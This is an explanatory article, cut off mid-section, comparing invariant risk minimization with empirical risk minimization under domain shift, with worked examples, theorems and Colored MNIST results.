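# Invariant Risk Minimization and Empirical Risk Minimization: How Their Feature Representations Differ Under Domain Shift

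## The two training methods and the problem of domain shift

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the standard way to train a machine-learning model. A developer pools the labelled examples and adjusts the model to minimize its average error on them. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a newer method for data from several distinct sources, such as different hospitals or cameras. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed keeping the sources separate during training and looking for features that have the same relationship to the label in all of them.

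The choice between IRM and ERM matters most when people use a model on data from a different source than its training data. Researchers call this difference domain shift. A model can do very well on new examples from familiar sources but badly on examples from a new source, and this failure can't be detected from its training error. IRM was designed for this situation, but *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) describes its practical usefulness for language tasks as a matter of debate.

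### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with pictures of cows and camels. Most pictures of cows show green pasture, and most pictures of camels show desert. A neural network trained on such pictures reaches a low error but then mislabels an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. It has learned to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, which gives the right label for nearly all the training pictures. The colour of the ground is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in training but whose relation to the label changes between environments. The shape of the animal is an invariant feature, because its relation to the label is the same in every environment.

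Some training pictures will break the colour rule. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) describes how a network can fit those too, by using colour to classify the majority and memorising the labels of the few exceptions. Training error falls to zero, but the network still classifies new pictures of cows on beaches as camels.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial image-recognition service a picture of a cow in a pasture, and it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal. In a controlled test, the researchers then used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed outdoor cameras that photograph passing wildlife. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten places in the American Southwest and tested it on pictures from other days at those places and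 from nine new places. The error was 19.06% at the familiar places and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these figures to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at the new places was still more than twice as high. Background clutter is therefore probably only part of the problem, since lighting and camera angle also differ between places.

Low training error doesn't show which rule a network has learned. Lopez-Paz gives a clearer example, a network that adds three-digit binary numbers without error. It may have learned the carry rule or memorized a table of answers (there are at most 64 pairs of numbers), and only longer sums would distinguish the two. When many solutions fit the data, which one a method finds depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to favor some of those solutions over others. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that large networks trained by stochastic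 gradient descent, the usual procedure of many small corrections, are biased towards simple solutions. Spurious cues are often simpler to detect, as when a picture contains a large patch of green that is easier to pick up than the outline of a cow.

### Environments, risk and the two parts of a model

An environment, or domain, is a source of data with its own joint distribution Pᵉ(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y. One camera is an environment, and so is one hospital; for text, Grunenwald and colleagues offer the example of formal book reviews and informal tweets. The risk of a model f in environment e is its expected loss there:

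Rᵉ(f) = E[ℓ(f(Xᵉ), Yᵉ)]

The loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the true label. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate.

The model f can be split into a representation Φ and a classifier w. The representation turns a raw input x into features Φ(x), a list of numbers that may stand for colours, textures or shapes, and so determines what information the classifier can use. The classifier, often a single linear layer, decides how much weight each feature gets and produces a prediction, so that f(x) = w(Φ(x)).

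Given n examples pooled from all the training environments, ERM picks the model with the lowest average loss:

f_ERM = argmin over f of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The reasoning behind the formula comes from statistical learning theory. The true distribution is unknown, so one minimises the average loss on a sample instead of the true risk, as Vapnik explains in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. If the sample is large enough for the richness of the set of functions, the average loss is close to the true risk for all of them at once. This argument assumes that every example, in training and afterwards, comes from one fixed distribution, which is not the case under domain shift.

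For a model that has to work in unfamiliar places, Arjovsky and colleagues aim at a different quantity, the worst-case risk:

R_OOD(f) = max over e in 𝓔_all of Rᵉ(f)

Here OOD stands for "out-of-distribution", and 𝓔_all contains every environment the model might encounter, including hypothetical ones. Developers have data only from a smaller set of training environments, 𝓔_tr, so they cannot compute the worst-case risk directly.

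Some invented numbers show how far the two targets can part. Suppose cows and camels are equally common. In one country 80% of cows stand on grass and 80% of camels on sand; in another country both figures are 90%. Suppose also that a rule based on shape is right for 80% of pictures anywhere, because many of the animals are small or half hidden. On equal amounts of data from the two countries, the colour rule errs on 15% of pictures and the shape rule on 20%, so ERM, choosing between these two, takes colour. In a third country only 10% of each animal stand on their usual ground. The colour rule now errs on 90% of pictures and the shape rule still on 20%. (Colored MNIST, a common test in this field, has a similar construction, with coloured digits in place of animals.)

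IRM uses the difference between the first two countries. It is designed to find a representation on which the same classifier is best in every training environment. A green background means a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second, so the best classifier on colour differs between them and colour does not meet this condition. Shape does, because it is right 80% of the time in both. This works only with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as the squared error or the cross-entropy. If the loss counted only whether answers were right or wrong, "green means cow" would be the best colour rule in both countries, and colour would meet the condition too.

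Arjovsky and colleagues point out that developers commonly lose this information before training starts, when they shuffle all examples together and erase the record of which source each one came from. The information can also be missing from the data itself. If the figure had been 90% in both countries, colour would have looked as stable as shape. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, notes more generally that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors.

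### Three kinds of shift

Domain shift takes several forms, and a method that handles one may not handle another. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three pure cases, which the table restates with examples. Here, p is the training distribution and q is the distribution where the model is used.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
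| Covariate shift | The inputs: q(x) ≠ p(x) | The label given the input: q(y given x) = p(y given x) | More of the pictures come from night-time |
| Concept shift | The label given the input: q(y given x) ≠ p(y given x) | The inputs: q(x) = p(x) | The same shadow on a scan more often turns out to be a tumour |
| Prior probability shift | The class proportions: q(y) ≠ p(y) | The inputs within each class: q(x given y) = p(x given y) | Camels become more common, but each animal looks as it did before |

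Real shifts tend to combine these. In the camera-trap test, Beery and colleagues checked whether a different mix of species could explain the doubled error, and found that the overall mix was similar at the old and new locations.

Whether a shift counts as covariate shift or concept shift also depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the raw pixels, the move to a beach is covariate shift, because a picture of a cow on sand shows a cow in any environment. If the input is a representation that keeps only the colour of the ground, the same move is concept shift, because beige used to indicate a camel and now often indicates a cow. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) presents a theory that applies to both raw inputs and learned representations. It also shows that the existing definition of concept shift fails when the new environment contains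 inputs that the old one lacked, because the old distribution does not determine what label those inputs should have.

Even for raw inputs, the relation to the label is not always stable. Arjovsky and colleagues expect it to be stable when people label pictures by looking at them. They are less confident when the label comes from another source, such as a biopsy result used to label an X-ray.

A shift in class proportions can also change the best classifier, even when each class looks the same as before. Suppose camels go from half of all pictures to nine-tenths. If a blurred outline fits a cow and a camel equally well, the probability that it is a camel rises from 50% to 90%, so the best classifier based on shape changes. When Grunenwald and colleagues argue for IRM in tasks where the label gives rise to the features, they therefore require class proportions to stay stable across environments.

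### Measuring errors and features

Cross-domain error is a model's error in an environment that supplied none of its training data. In the notation above, it is Rᵉ(w∘Φ) for some e outside 𝓔_tr, where w∘Φ is the whole model. The 41.04% at the new camera sites is an example. Chen and Xia call cross-domain error the target-domain error, and theorists usually try to bound it by the source-domain error plus some measure of the shift. It is a weaker measure than worst-case risk because it covers only the environments tested, so a low error at one new camera site does little to guarantee a low error at the next.

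Users care about this number, but it is a poor guide to what a network has learned. In a fourth country, half of the animals of each kind might stand on grass and half on sand, so that colour does not help to identify them. One network's representation holds only colour. Another's holds colour and shape, but its classifier puts all the weight on colour. Both networks err on 50% of pictures. A new classifier w would reduce the second network's error to 20%, but no w would improve the first. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, raise this objection to the standard practice of training a whole network and testing it in a new domain, which measures the features and classifier only in combination. To find out which is at fault, a researcher has to hold one of them fixed, usually by last-layer retraining, which freezes Φ and fits only a new linear w.

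Class-conditional variance measures the spread of a feature among examples of the same class, within one environment or across several. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, use a model in which the label y is +1 or −1. Invariant features follow a normal distribution with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c², which are the same in every environment. Environmental features, the counterpart of ground colour, have mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², which can both differ between environments. Within environment e, the two class-conditional variances are σ_c² and σ_e². Across several environments, changes in μ_e add to the spread of the environmental features.

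The variance affects invariance because the best weight on a feature in this model is 2μ/σ². If μ_e stays the same while σ_e² doubles, the best weight halves, so no single classifier on that feature is best in both environments. If both double, the best weight does not change, and a method that checks only the classifier will treat the feature as stable.

Rosenfeld and colleagues distinguish methods that equalise the overall distribution of features across domains, p(Φ(x)), from methods that equalise it within each class, p(Φ(x) given y). IRM instead seeks features for which the average label, given the features, is the same in every domain. Features can meet this condition even if their distribution within a class changes. For example, if cattle have long horns in one country and none in another, the shape features of cows differ between the two, but shape may identify a cow equally well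 in both.

### Four positions

Lopez-Paz, who helped invent IRM, wrote in November 2026 that the empirical evidence for its superiority over ERM "was limited". Researchers disagree about what prevents good performance in new environments. Arjovsky and colleagues hold that invariance training removes unstable features, so models keep working when the environment changes. Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the penalty meant to enforce invariance often fails to remove those features. Two years later, the same three authors argued that the features ERM learns may already suffice, leaving the classifier on top of them as the main thing to fix. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that ERM learns both invariant and spurious features and that invariance training rarely adds new ones, so the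 result depends on which features the network learned first.

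## The case for invariance training

A rule built only on correlations that are stable across sources usually has a higher training error than the rule ERM would choose. Arjovsky and colleagues accept this higher training error to reduce error in new environments, and a small regression problem shows how large both differences can be.

### A cause, an effect and two rules

Their Example 1 has a numerical target Y and two inputs. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of it:

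X₁ = N(0, σ²)

Y = X₁ + N(0, σ²)

X₂ = Y + N(0, 1)

Here N(0, v) is independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance v. For example, Y might be the severity of an illness, X₁ a patient's exposure to its cause, and X₂ a laboratory test result. The training data come from two environments, such as two hospitals, with σ² = 10 in one and σ² = 20 in the other.

A least-squares regression on both inputs gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂, the test reading, a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). In the hospital where σ² = 10, the weights are 1/11 and 10/11. X₂ gets most of the weight because it differs from Y by noise of variance 1, while X₁ differs from Y by noise of variance 10. In the hospital where σ² = 20, the weights are 1/21 and 20/21. The weight in a regression on X₂ alone also changes, from 20/21 in the first hospital to 40/41 in the second. Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same weight, 1,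 in both hospitals. This invariant rule is equivalent to giving X₁ a weight of 1 and X₂ a weight of 0.

The rule with weights 1/11 and 10/11 misses Y by ε/11 − 10η/11, where ε is the noise in Y and η is the noise in X₂. At σ² = 10, its mean squared error is therefore (10 + 100·Var(η))/121. In training, Var(η) is 1, so the error is 0.91. The invariant rule misses Y by ε, so its mean squared error is 10, eleven times as large. If a new hospital has a poor instrument that raises Var(η) to 100, the two-input rule's error rises to 82.7, while the invariant rule's error is still 10.

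The two rules have equal error when the noise on X₂ has variance 12. Someone who knows that no instrument will be that noisy should therefore prefer the two-input rule, at least at this σ². Arjovsky and colleagues want protection against a much wider range of environments, including one where X₂ is stuck at a million. Over that range, only the invariant rule has a finite worst-case error, because its error never exceeds the largest allowed value of σ².

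Trained on equal amounts of data from the two hospitals, ERM learns weights of 1/16 and 15/16 instead of this rule. Some older alternatives also fail. A method that requires features to have the same distribution in every environment would reject X₁, because its variance is 10 in one hospital and 20 in the other. Invariant causal prediction, a statistical procedure that inspired IRM, selects inputs for which the prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment. It would also reject X₁, because the noise in Y differs between the hospitals.

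### The objective

IRM looks for a representation Φ and a classifier w that solve a two-level problem:

minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: w ∈ argmin over w̄ of Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ), for every e in 𝓔_tr

The upper line minimizes the total error over the training environments. The lower line requires that, in each of these environments, no other classifier on the same features has a lower error than w. Without this constraint, the problem is ordinary ERM. The constraint alone is not enough, because a representation that discards all information also satisfies it. In Example 1, always predicting zero is invariant, but its error at σ² = 10 is 20, twice that of the rule based on X₁.

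With squared error or cross-entropy, the lower line requires the average label, given the features, to be the same in every environment. It places no condition on feature values that occur in only one environment. Lopez-Paz gives an equivalent statement for cross-entropy with unrestricted classifiers: once the features are known, the environment an example came from gives no further information about its label.

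### From the objective to IRMv1

This problem is hard to solve directly because checking each candidate Φ means fitting the best classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty that measures how far w is from being the best classifier in environment e. A coefficient λ weights the penalty relative to the error. The penalty must also be one that gradient descent can reduce.

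For a linear classifier with squared error, the best choice in environment e has a known formula:

wᵉ = E[Φ(Xᵉ)Φ(Xᵉ)ᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φ(Xᵉ)Yᵉ]

The squared distance ‖w − wᵉ‖², where wᵉ is the best classifier for environment e, is an obvious penalty but works badly. Example 1 shows why when the representation is Φ = (X₁, cX₂) and the classifier is w = (1, 0). The number c controls how much of X₂ the representation retains, and c = 0 gives the invariant solution. When c is small but not zero, the best classifier compensates for the shrunken feature with a large weight, which is 10/(11c) at σ² = 10. The distance therefore grows without bound as c approaches 0, yet it is zero at c = 0.

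The repair is to avoid inverting the matrix. The best classifier satisfies the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵀ]wᵉ = E[ΦY], which say that the remaining errors are uncorrelated with every feature. One can measure how badly w violates them:

D_lin = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖²

This quantity is zero exactly when w is optimal. In the example it equals 100c², which is smooth and has its minimum at c = 0.

| c (share of X₂ retained) | Distance between classifiers | Violation of the normal equations |
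|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting from c = 1, a training procedure that followed decreasing values in the middle column would move away from the invariant solution, but following decreasing values in the right-hand column would lead to it.

Training could shrink the new penalty without making the representation more invariant. Multiplying the features by 0.01 and the classifier by 100 leaves every prediction the same but reduces D_lin by a factor of 10,000. Fixing the classifier w prevents this and, in principle, doesn't restrict the model, because Φ can absorb any invertible change to w. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a single number is enough for linear models, so they set w = 1.0. The representation Φ now outputs the prediction itself, and w is a dummy that only multiplies it.

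For squared error, the violation of the normal equations is, up to a constant factor, the squared derivative of the risk with respect to this dummy. The derivative exists for other losses too, which gives the general method, IRMv1:

minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·‖∇_{w | w=1.0} Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ]

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe the penalty as a measure of how much locally rescaling Φ could improve it. The penalty is positive if scaling all predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error in some environment. When λ = 0, the method is ERM. During training, Arjovsky and colleagues estimate the squared derivative by multiplying derivatives from two separate batches of data, because squaring one noisy estimate would make the result too large on average.

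Example 1 shows the penalty at work. For a rule aX₁ + bX₂, half the derivative in an environment with noise σ² is

σ²·[(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b²

For the ERM weights, 1/16 and 15/16, the derivative is +0.29 in the first hospital and −0.29 in the second. Smaller predictions would reduce the error in the first and larger predictions would reduce it in the second, and ERM balances the two. The penalty squares each derivative, so they no longer cancel. The penalty is zero at both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if the bracket and b² are both zero, which requires b = 0 and a equal to 0 or 1. These two solutions are the rule that always predicts zero and the invariant rule, and the invariant rule has the lower error.

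With more inputs, each environment confines the solutions to a curved surface, and these surfaces can meet in several separate pieces, one of which contains the zero rule. The problem is not convex, so the outcome can depend on where training starts. Arjovsky and colleagues also left open whether a non-invariant rule could pass a test based on a linear classifier and still have a low error. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) later found that it could.

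### The linear guarantee

A rule that is invariant in two hospitals need not be invariant in a third. Theorem 9 of the 2019 paper gives conditions under which the step from the training environments to all environments is valid. It assumes that the label depends on hidden variables Z₁ through a fixed linear relation:

Y = Z₁·γ + ε

The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. A second set of hidden variables, Z₂, may be correlated with Z₁ and with ε in any way, and these correlations may differ between environments. The learner observes only X, a fixed linear mixture of Z₁ and Z₂ with d components, from which some linear map can recover Z₁. This mixing brings the setup closer to images, where no single pixel causes the label.

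Suppose Φ is a linear representation of rank r, meaning it retains r independent directions of X. By the theorem, if the training environments are diverse enough and a classifier on Φ satisfies the normal equations in all of them, the resulting rule is invariant across every environment the model allows.

The proof is by contradiction. Let x be the difference between the learned coefficients and the correct ones, and suppose x is not zero. For each environment, define the vector qₑ = E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε]. The normal equations then reduce to Φqₑ = 0. Since Φ has rank r, the vectors it sends to zero lie in a space of d − r dimensions. If the vectors qₑ from the training environments span more than d − r dimensions, they cannot all satisfy Φqₑ = 0, so x must be zero.

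"Diverse enough" therefore means that these vectors span more than d − r dimensions for every non-zero x. The condition also requires more than d − r + d/r environments. With 100 input components, a representation of rank 1 needs more than 199 environments, one of rank 10 needs more than 100, and one of rank 50 needs more than 52. Higher-rank representations, which discard less information, need fewer environments. With enough environments, the spanning condition fails only on a set of measure zero among the possible second moments of X.

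Few datasets come from that many sources. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in their experiments. Two were also enough in the calculation above, although the formula requires more than three. A more serious limit is that the theorem covers only linear models. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to state a similar condition for the nonlinear representations that neural networks learn, but could not prove that it usually holds.

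Having many sources does not help unless they differ in distribution. Two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them cannot show whether a relation is stable across distributions. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable creates differences, but it can destroy the stable relation that training is meant to find.

Arjovsky and colleagues connect this theory to causation by treating each environment as an intervention on one system of causes and effects, such as replacing the instrument that produces X₂. An intervention is allowed if it leaves the average of Y given its direct causes unchanged and keeps the noise in Y within a finite range. A rule is invariant across all allowed environments if and only if it uses only Y's direct causes to predict Y, and such a rule also has the lowest worst-case error. This is why they expect stability across environments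 to reveal something about mechanisms, even where nobody can draw a causal diagram of the inputs.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* tests the linear theory on larger versions of Example 1, with ten causes and ten effects. Some versions add hidden variables that influence all the others, and others scramble the inputs. There are eight set-ups, each with 1,000 samples and three training environments. Across them, IRM came closest to the true weights on the causes and to zero weight on the effects. In most set-ups, it was orders of magnitude more accurate than ERM.

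### Beyond the range of the training environments

Robust optimization, an alternative to IRM, minimizes the largest error in any training environment, usually after subtracting a baseline so that a noisy environment does not dominate. IRM also aims to reduce worst-case risk, but across unseen environments as well as the training ones. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, the robust solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, so robust optimization amounts to ERM with some environments weighted more heavily than others.

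In Example 1, no such weighting produces the invariant rule. If s is the weighted average of the two values of σ², the best weight on X₂ is s/(s + 1). This lies between 0.909 and 0.952 however the hospitals are weighted, while the invariant rule gives X₂ a weight of 0. The reweighted rules work well for noise levels between those of the two hospitals, which is interpolation. The invariant rule has the right weights at any noise level, which is what Arjovsky and colleagues mean when they say that invariance "buys extrapolation powers". At σ² = 0.1, for example, the ERM rule has an error of 0.88 and the invariant rule an error of 0.10. The invariant rule does better only when the relation between the label and its effects has changed enough. At σ² = 40, with the instrument unchanged, the ERM rule would still be far more accurate.

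*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) points out that robust optimization assumes the test distribution is a mixture of the training distributions, which isn't true in many applications.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known evidence for IRM with a neural network comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial task based on the MNIST handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They colored each digit red or green according to its final label, with exceptions for 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

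A rule that uses only the color is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so it averages 85% in training but gets 10% at test. A rule that uses only the digit is right 75% of the time everywhere, because of the flipped labels. Combining the two cues doesn't raise training accuracy above 85%. When they conflict in the pooled data, the color is right about 65% of the time, so the most accurate rule always follows the color. The design depends on the 25% label noise because it makes the digit, the stable cue, less predictive in training than the color.

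Arjovsky and colleagues trained each model ten times. The table gives average accuracies, with standard deviations for the trained models.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |
| Color rule (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Digit rule (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

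ERM behaves much like the color rule. Its training accuracy is slightly above 85%, which suggests that the network also memorized some individual images, and its test accuracy of 17.1% suggests that it used shape a little. IRM's accuracy is almost 17 points lower than ERM's in training but almost 50 points higher at test. Its test accuracy is about six points below that of the grayscale model, which cannot use color because its images contain none.

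Kamath and colleagues reduced each image to two bits, one for the digit group and one for the color, with labels of +1 and −1. This removes the network and the sampling noise, so the problem can be solved exactly. When the digit points to +1 and the color to −1, ERM outputs −0.31, so its prediction follows the color. IRM outputs +0.5 or −0.5 based on the digit alone. In the test environment, ERM is wrong 90% of the time. Measured as half the squared error, its loss there is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for IRM and 0.5 for always predicting zero. At these noise levels, the version of IRM with a linear classifier reaches the same solution as the full objective.

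The 66.9% came from settings tuned by a random search over 50 trials, according to *Fishr* (2021), which reused the original code. In these settings, the penalty stays weak for the first 190 of 501 passes through the data, then its weight jumps to about 91,257. When Ahuja and colleagues rebuilt the task, IRM again did far better at test, averaging 62.8% against 10.5% for ERM and 15.2% for robust optimization, but its results varied a good deal from run to run, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points.

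Accuracy doesn't directly show whether a model is invariant, so Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted its outputs. The network reduces each image to a single number h, and a higher h means more confidence in label 1. For each environment, they plotted P(y = 1 given h), the share of images with output h whose label is 1. If the model is invariant, the curves for all environments coincide. A rule based only on color would fail this test badly, because among images with the color that usually goes with label 1, the share with that label is 80%, 90% or 10%, depending on the environment.

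In the plots, the IRM model's curves lie closer together than the ERM model's, both across the two training environments and across all three environments. The IRM curves still separate at extreme values of h. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that too few images have such values for the training procedure to detect small differences between environments. Some of the curves have shapes that no linear classifier could match, which is one reason to try nonlinear versions of the test.

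### How different the environments must be

The original experiment used one pair of training environments. Choe and colleagues varied the gap between the two environments' rates of disagreement between color and label, with the average rate at 20%. IRMv1 did better than chance once the rates were 5 percentage points apart, and its test accuracy rose steadily as the gap widened. At the widest gaps, it came close to the 70.6% accuracy of a grayscale model.

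Even the best features in real data are rarely perfectly stable. Arjovsky and colleagues had argued that IRM should still return an approximately invariant rule when the invariance holds only approximately, because its solution responds smoothly to the data. Choe and colleagues tested this by making the rate of flipped labels differ between the two training environments, so that shape also became an unstable predictor of the label. With a difference of 5 percentage points, IRMv1 still reached 70.4% test accuracy. At 10 points, shape was as unstable as color, and accuracy fell to about 50%. At larger differences, the model came to rely on color, and accuracy fell towards that of ERM. IRMv1 therefore favors whichever cue varies less between training environments, whether or not a person would call that cue the real one.

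The same group built a text version from movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative. They flipped a quarter of the labels, then added a period to most positive sentences and an exclamation mark to most negative ones. In the test data, they reversed the punctuation pattern. ERM scored 30.4% at test and IRMv1 scored 61.4%, almost the same as the 61.5% of a model trained without the added punctuation. The classifier was a simple model that averages word vectors, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

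### Where ERM should do well

The 2019 paper ends with a dialogue between two fictional students, who accept that ERM may work well for much of ordinary supervised learning. When several annotators check each picture, for example, the label is almost a deterministic function of the picture, and ERM has a good chance of finding that function. The students expect invariance to help more where the label isn't produced from the input.

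Their argument is clearest in the realizable case, where some available model makes no errors. The best invariant rule then has zero error in every environment, so looking for zero training error is a sensible way to find it. Even so, ERM might need data from many environments. It could also perform poorly if inputs do not overlap across environments, or if there are too few examples for the size of the model.

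An experiment in *Fishr* supports this concession. It repeated Colored MNIST without flipping any labels, so the digit completely determined the label. ERM reached 91.8% test accuracy and IRM reached 82.2%. The experiment used settings tuned for the noisy version, which may have hurt IRM, but V-REx, a related method that penalizes differences in risk between environments, reached 95.3% with the same settings. Invariance training can still help when labels are clean, but ERM beat IRM here, reversing the original result, which shows how much that result depended on label noise.

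The students also advise against a strong penalty when the model is too simple for the task. If Y is the square of X and only linear rules are available, the only invariant rule is to predict zero, although X determines Y completely. In such cases they would use cross-validation to lower the penalty weight λ, which moves the method closer to ERM.

### The argument in 2026

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz restates the position as a claim about truth. Language models learn to produce probable text, but he argues that probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. If the training text said often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, a model that repeated the claim would be right by the standard of maximum likelihood training. A person would want the same claim from newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers, and would reject it if only the largest source agreed. Lopez-Paz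 adopts the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that an objective fact stays the same under all admissible transformations, and he treats training environments as examples of such transformations.

He condenses the idea into an instruction to frame a question so that its answer stays the same across situations. In *The Invariance Principle*, a book also from 2026, Lopez-Paz extends it to fairness, physics and cognitive science. The principle's breadth doesn't make up for the limited evidence that IRM beats ERM. Lopez-Paz admits the evidence is limited and offers two explanations. The first is that a label carries too few bits of information to determine which mechanism a model has learned. The second is that the two-level problem is so hard to solve that researchers had to use approximations such as IRMv1.

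Lopez-Paz proposes a method for language models that is meant to avoid both difficulties. A model would answer the same question from several perspectives, for example by assessing a set of symptoms as a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist. It would then extract what the answers have in common, or decline to answer if they share nothing. The written reasoning in the answers may reveal a spurious shortcut that a label alone would hide, provided the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. He presents this as a sketch and reports no experiments. He also notes that perspectives generated by one model are not independent sources, so comparing them cannot reveal an error present throughout its training data.

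The main objection he considers is that scale will make the principle unnecessary, because a large enough dataset would include every correlation in every environment and ordinary training would be enough. He replies that new environments keep appearing, so a model in use always encounters some conditions that its training data did not cover. This supports the need for some way to generalize to new conditions, but it doesn't show that an explicit invariance penalty is the best way. He also accepts that nobody has a general recipe for choosing the environments, and both his proposal and IRM depend on that choice.

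## The case that the invariance penalty often fails

Two training environments were enough to expose the one misleading cue in Colored MNIST, the color, but a photograph may contain many such cues. In 2020, Rosenfeld and colleagues asked how many environments IRM needs when there are many cues, and whether a low penalty means that a model has dropped its unstable features. Other researchers soon found that the practical form of IRM can fail even with a single unstable cue, and that in many classification tasks the invariance condition rules out too little. Several groups proposed repairs, each of which removes some of these failures but leaves others.

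### How many environments IRM needs

Rosenfeld and colleagues use the Gaussian model introduced earlier, now with d_c invariant features z_c and d_e environmental features z_e, so μ_c and μ_e are vectors. The learner sees only x = f(z_c, z_e), where f mixes the two groups without losing information. It has unlimited data from each of E training environments, so any failure comes from the objective rather than small samples. The target is the best classifier that uses only the invariant features. It gives them weights of 2μ_c/σ_c² and adds a constant that depends on how common each class is.

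Their first theorem covers linear mixing and linear representations. If the number of environments, E, is greater than the number of environmental dimensions, d_e, and the environments are not specially aligned, every non-zero predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint uses no environmental features. If E is at most d_e and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some representation uses environmental features, satisfies the constraint and has a lower training risk than the target, so IRM selects it over the target even with perfect optimization.

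An invented example with two environmental features shows how the loophole arises. Each feature has variance 1, and their means are (2, 1) in one training environment and (1, 2) in the other. Each is a stronger cue in one environment than in the other, so neither is stable. But their sum has mean 3 and the same variance in both environments, so the best weight on it is also the same in both, and it satisfies IRM's invariance condition. If the only invariant feature has mean 1 and variance 1, it gives an error of 15.9% on its own, and adding the sum cuts this to about 1%. In a new environment where the environmental features have means (−2, −1), the combined classifier misclassifies 93% of examples.

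A third training environment with means (2, 2) would close the loophole, because the sum has mean 4 there and no other combination of the two features has equal means in all three. In general, a direction p among the environmental features passes IRM's test if

pᵀμ_e = σ_e²·μ̃ for every training environment

where μ̃ is a fixed number. The mean and the variance then change in proportion, and the best weight stays at 2μ̃. This is one equation per environment in d_e unknowns, and linearly independent means guarantee a solution. When environments outnumber dimensions, at least one mean is a combination of the others. Substituting that combination into the conditions for a shared classifier produces a contradiction, unless the representation gives the environmental features no weight.

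The 2019 guarantee for linear regression also required many environments, but it did not establish what happens with fewer. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the guarantee did not link the rank of the representation to the IRM objective, so it did not show that IRM's solution would meet the required conditions. For complex data such as images, they expect the number of environments (E) to be smaller than the number of invariant feature dimensions (d_c) and far smaller than the number of environmental feature dimensions (d_e).

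The unstable solution need not use the invariant features. In the invented case, the sum alone has an error of 1.7%, compared with 15.9% for the invariant feature. A further theorem shows that when E is at most d_e, a predictor that uses only environmental features can satisfy the constraint. This predictor makes fewer errors than the target in every training environment where σ_e·μ̃ exceeds ‖μ_c‖/σ_c, provided the classes are not too unbalanced. Rosenfeld and colleagues ran simulations with randomly drawn means to see how many environments there could be before this condition failed. With an environmental variance of 1, it held until there were roughly d_e − d_c environments, which would be about 90 for 100 environmental and 10 invariant dimensions.

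They also trained IRM on data from the model, with three invariant and six environmental dimensions. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features, and 99.8% using the environmental ones as long as nothing shifted. They then reversed the environmental means at test time. With up to six training environments, IRM did about as badly as ERM, though occasional runs with exactly six found the invariant solution. With more than six, IRM did far better. Getting this result took careful tuning, because training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were right.

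V-REx has the same weakness. If all the environmental variances are equal, the loophole predictor has the same risk in every training environment, so its V-REx penalty is zero.

### A solution that only looks invariant

In the linear case, each new environment removes one degree of freedom. Degrees of freedom can't be counted this way when f is non-linear, so Rosenfeld and colleagues study the penalized objective instead. They construct a model that achieves a low value of this objective without being invariant.

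The construction places a ball around each class mean of each training environment, in the space of environmental features. In high dimensions, nearly all samples from a normal distribution lie at about the same distance from its mean, roughly σ_e·√d_e, so a ball with a slightly larger radius contains almost all of them. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls, and both the invariant and environmental features outside them. The classifier on top is the one ERM would choose.

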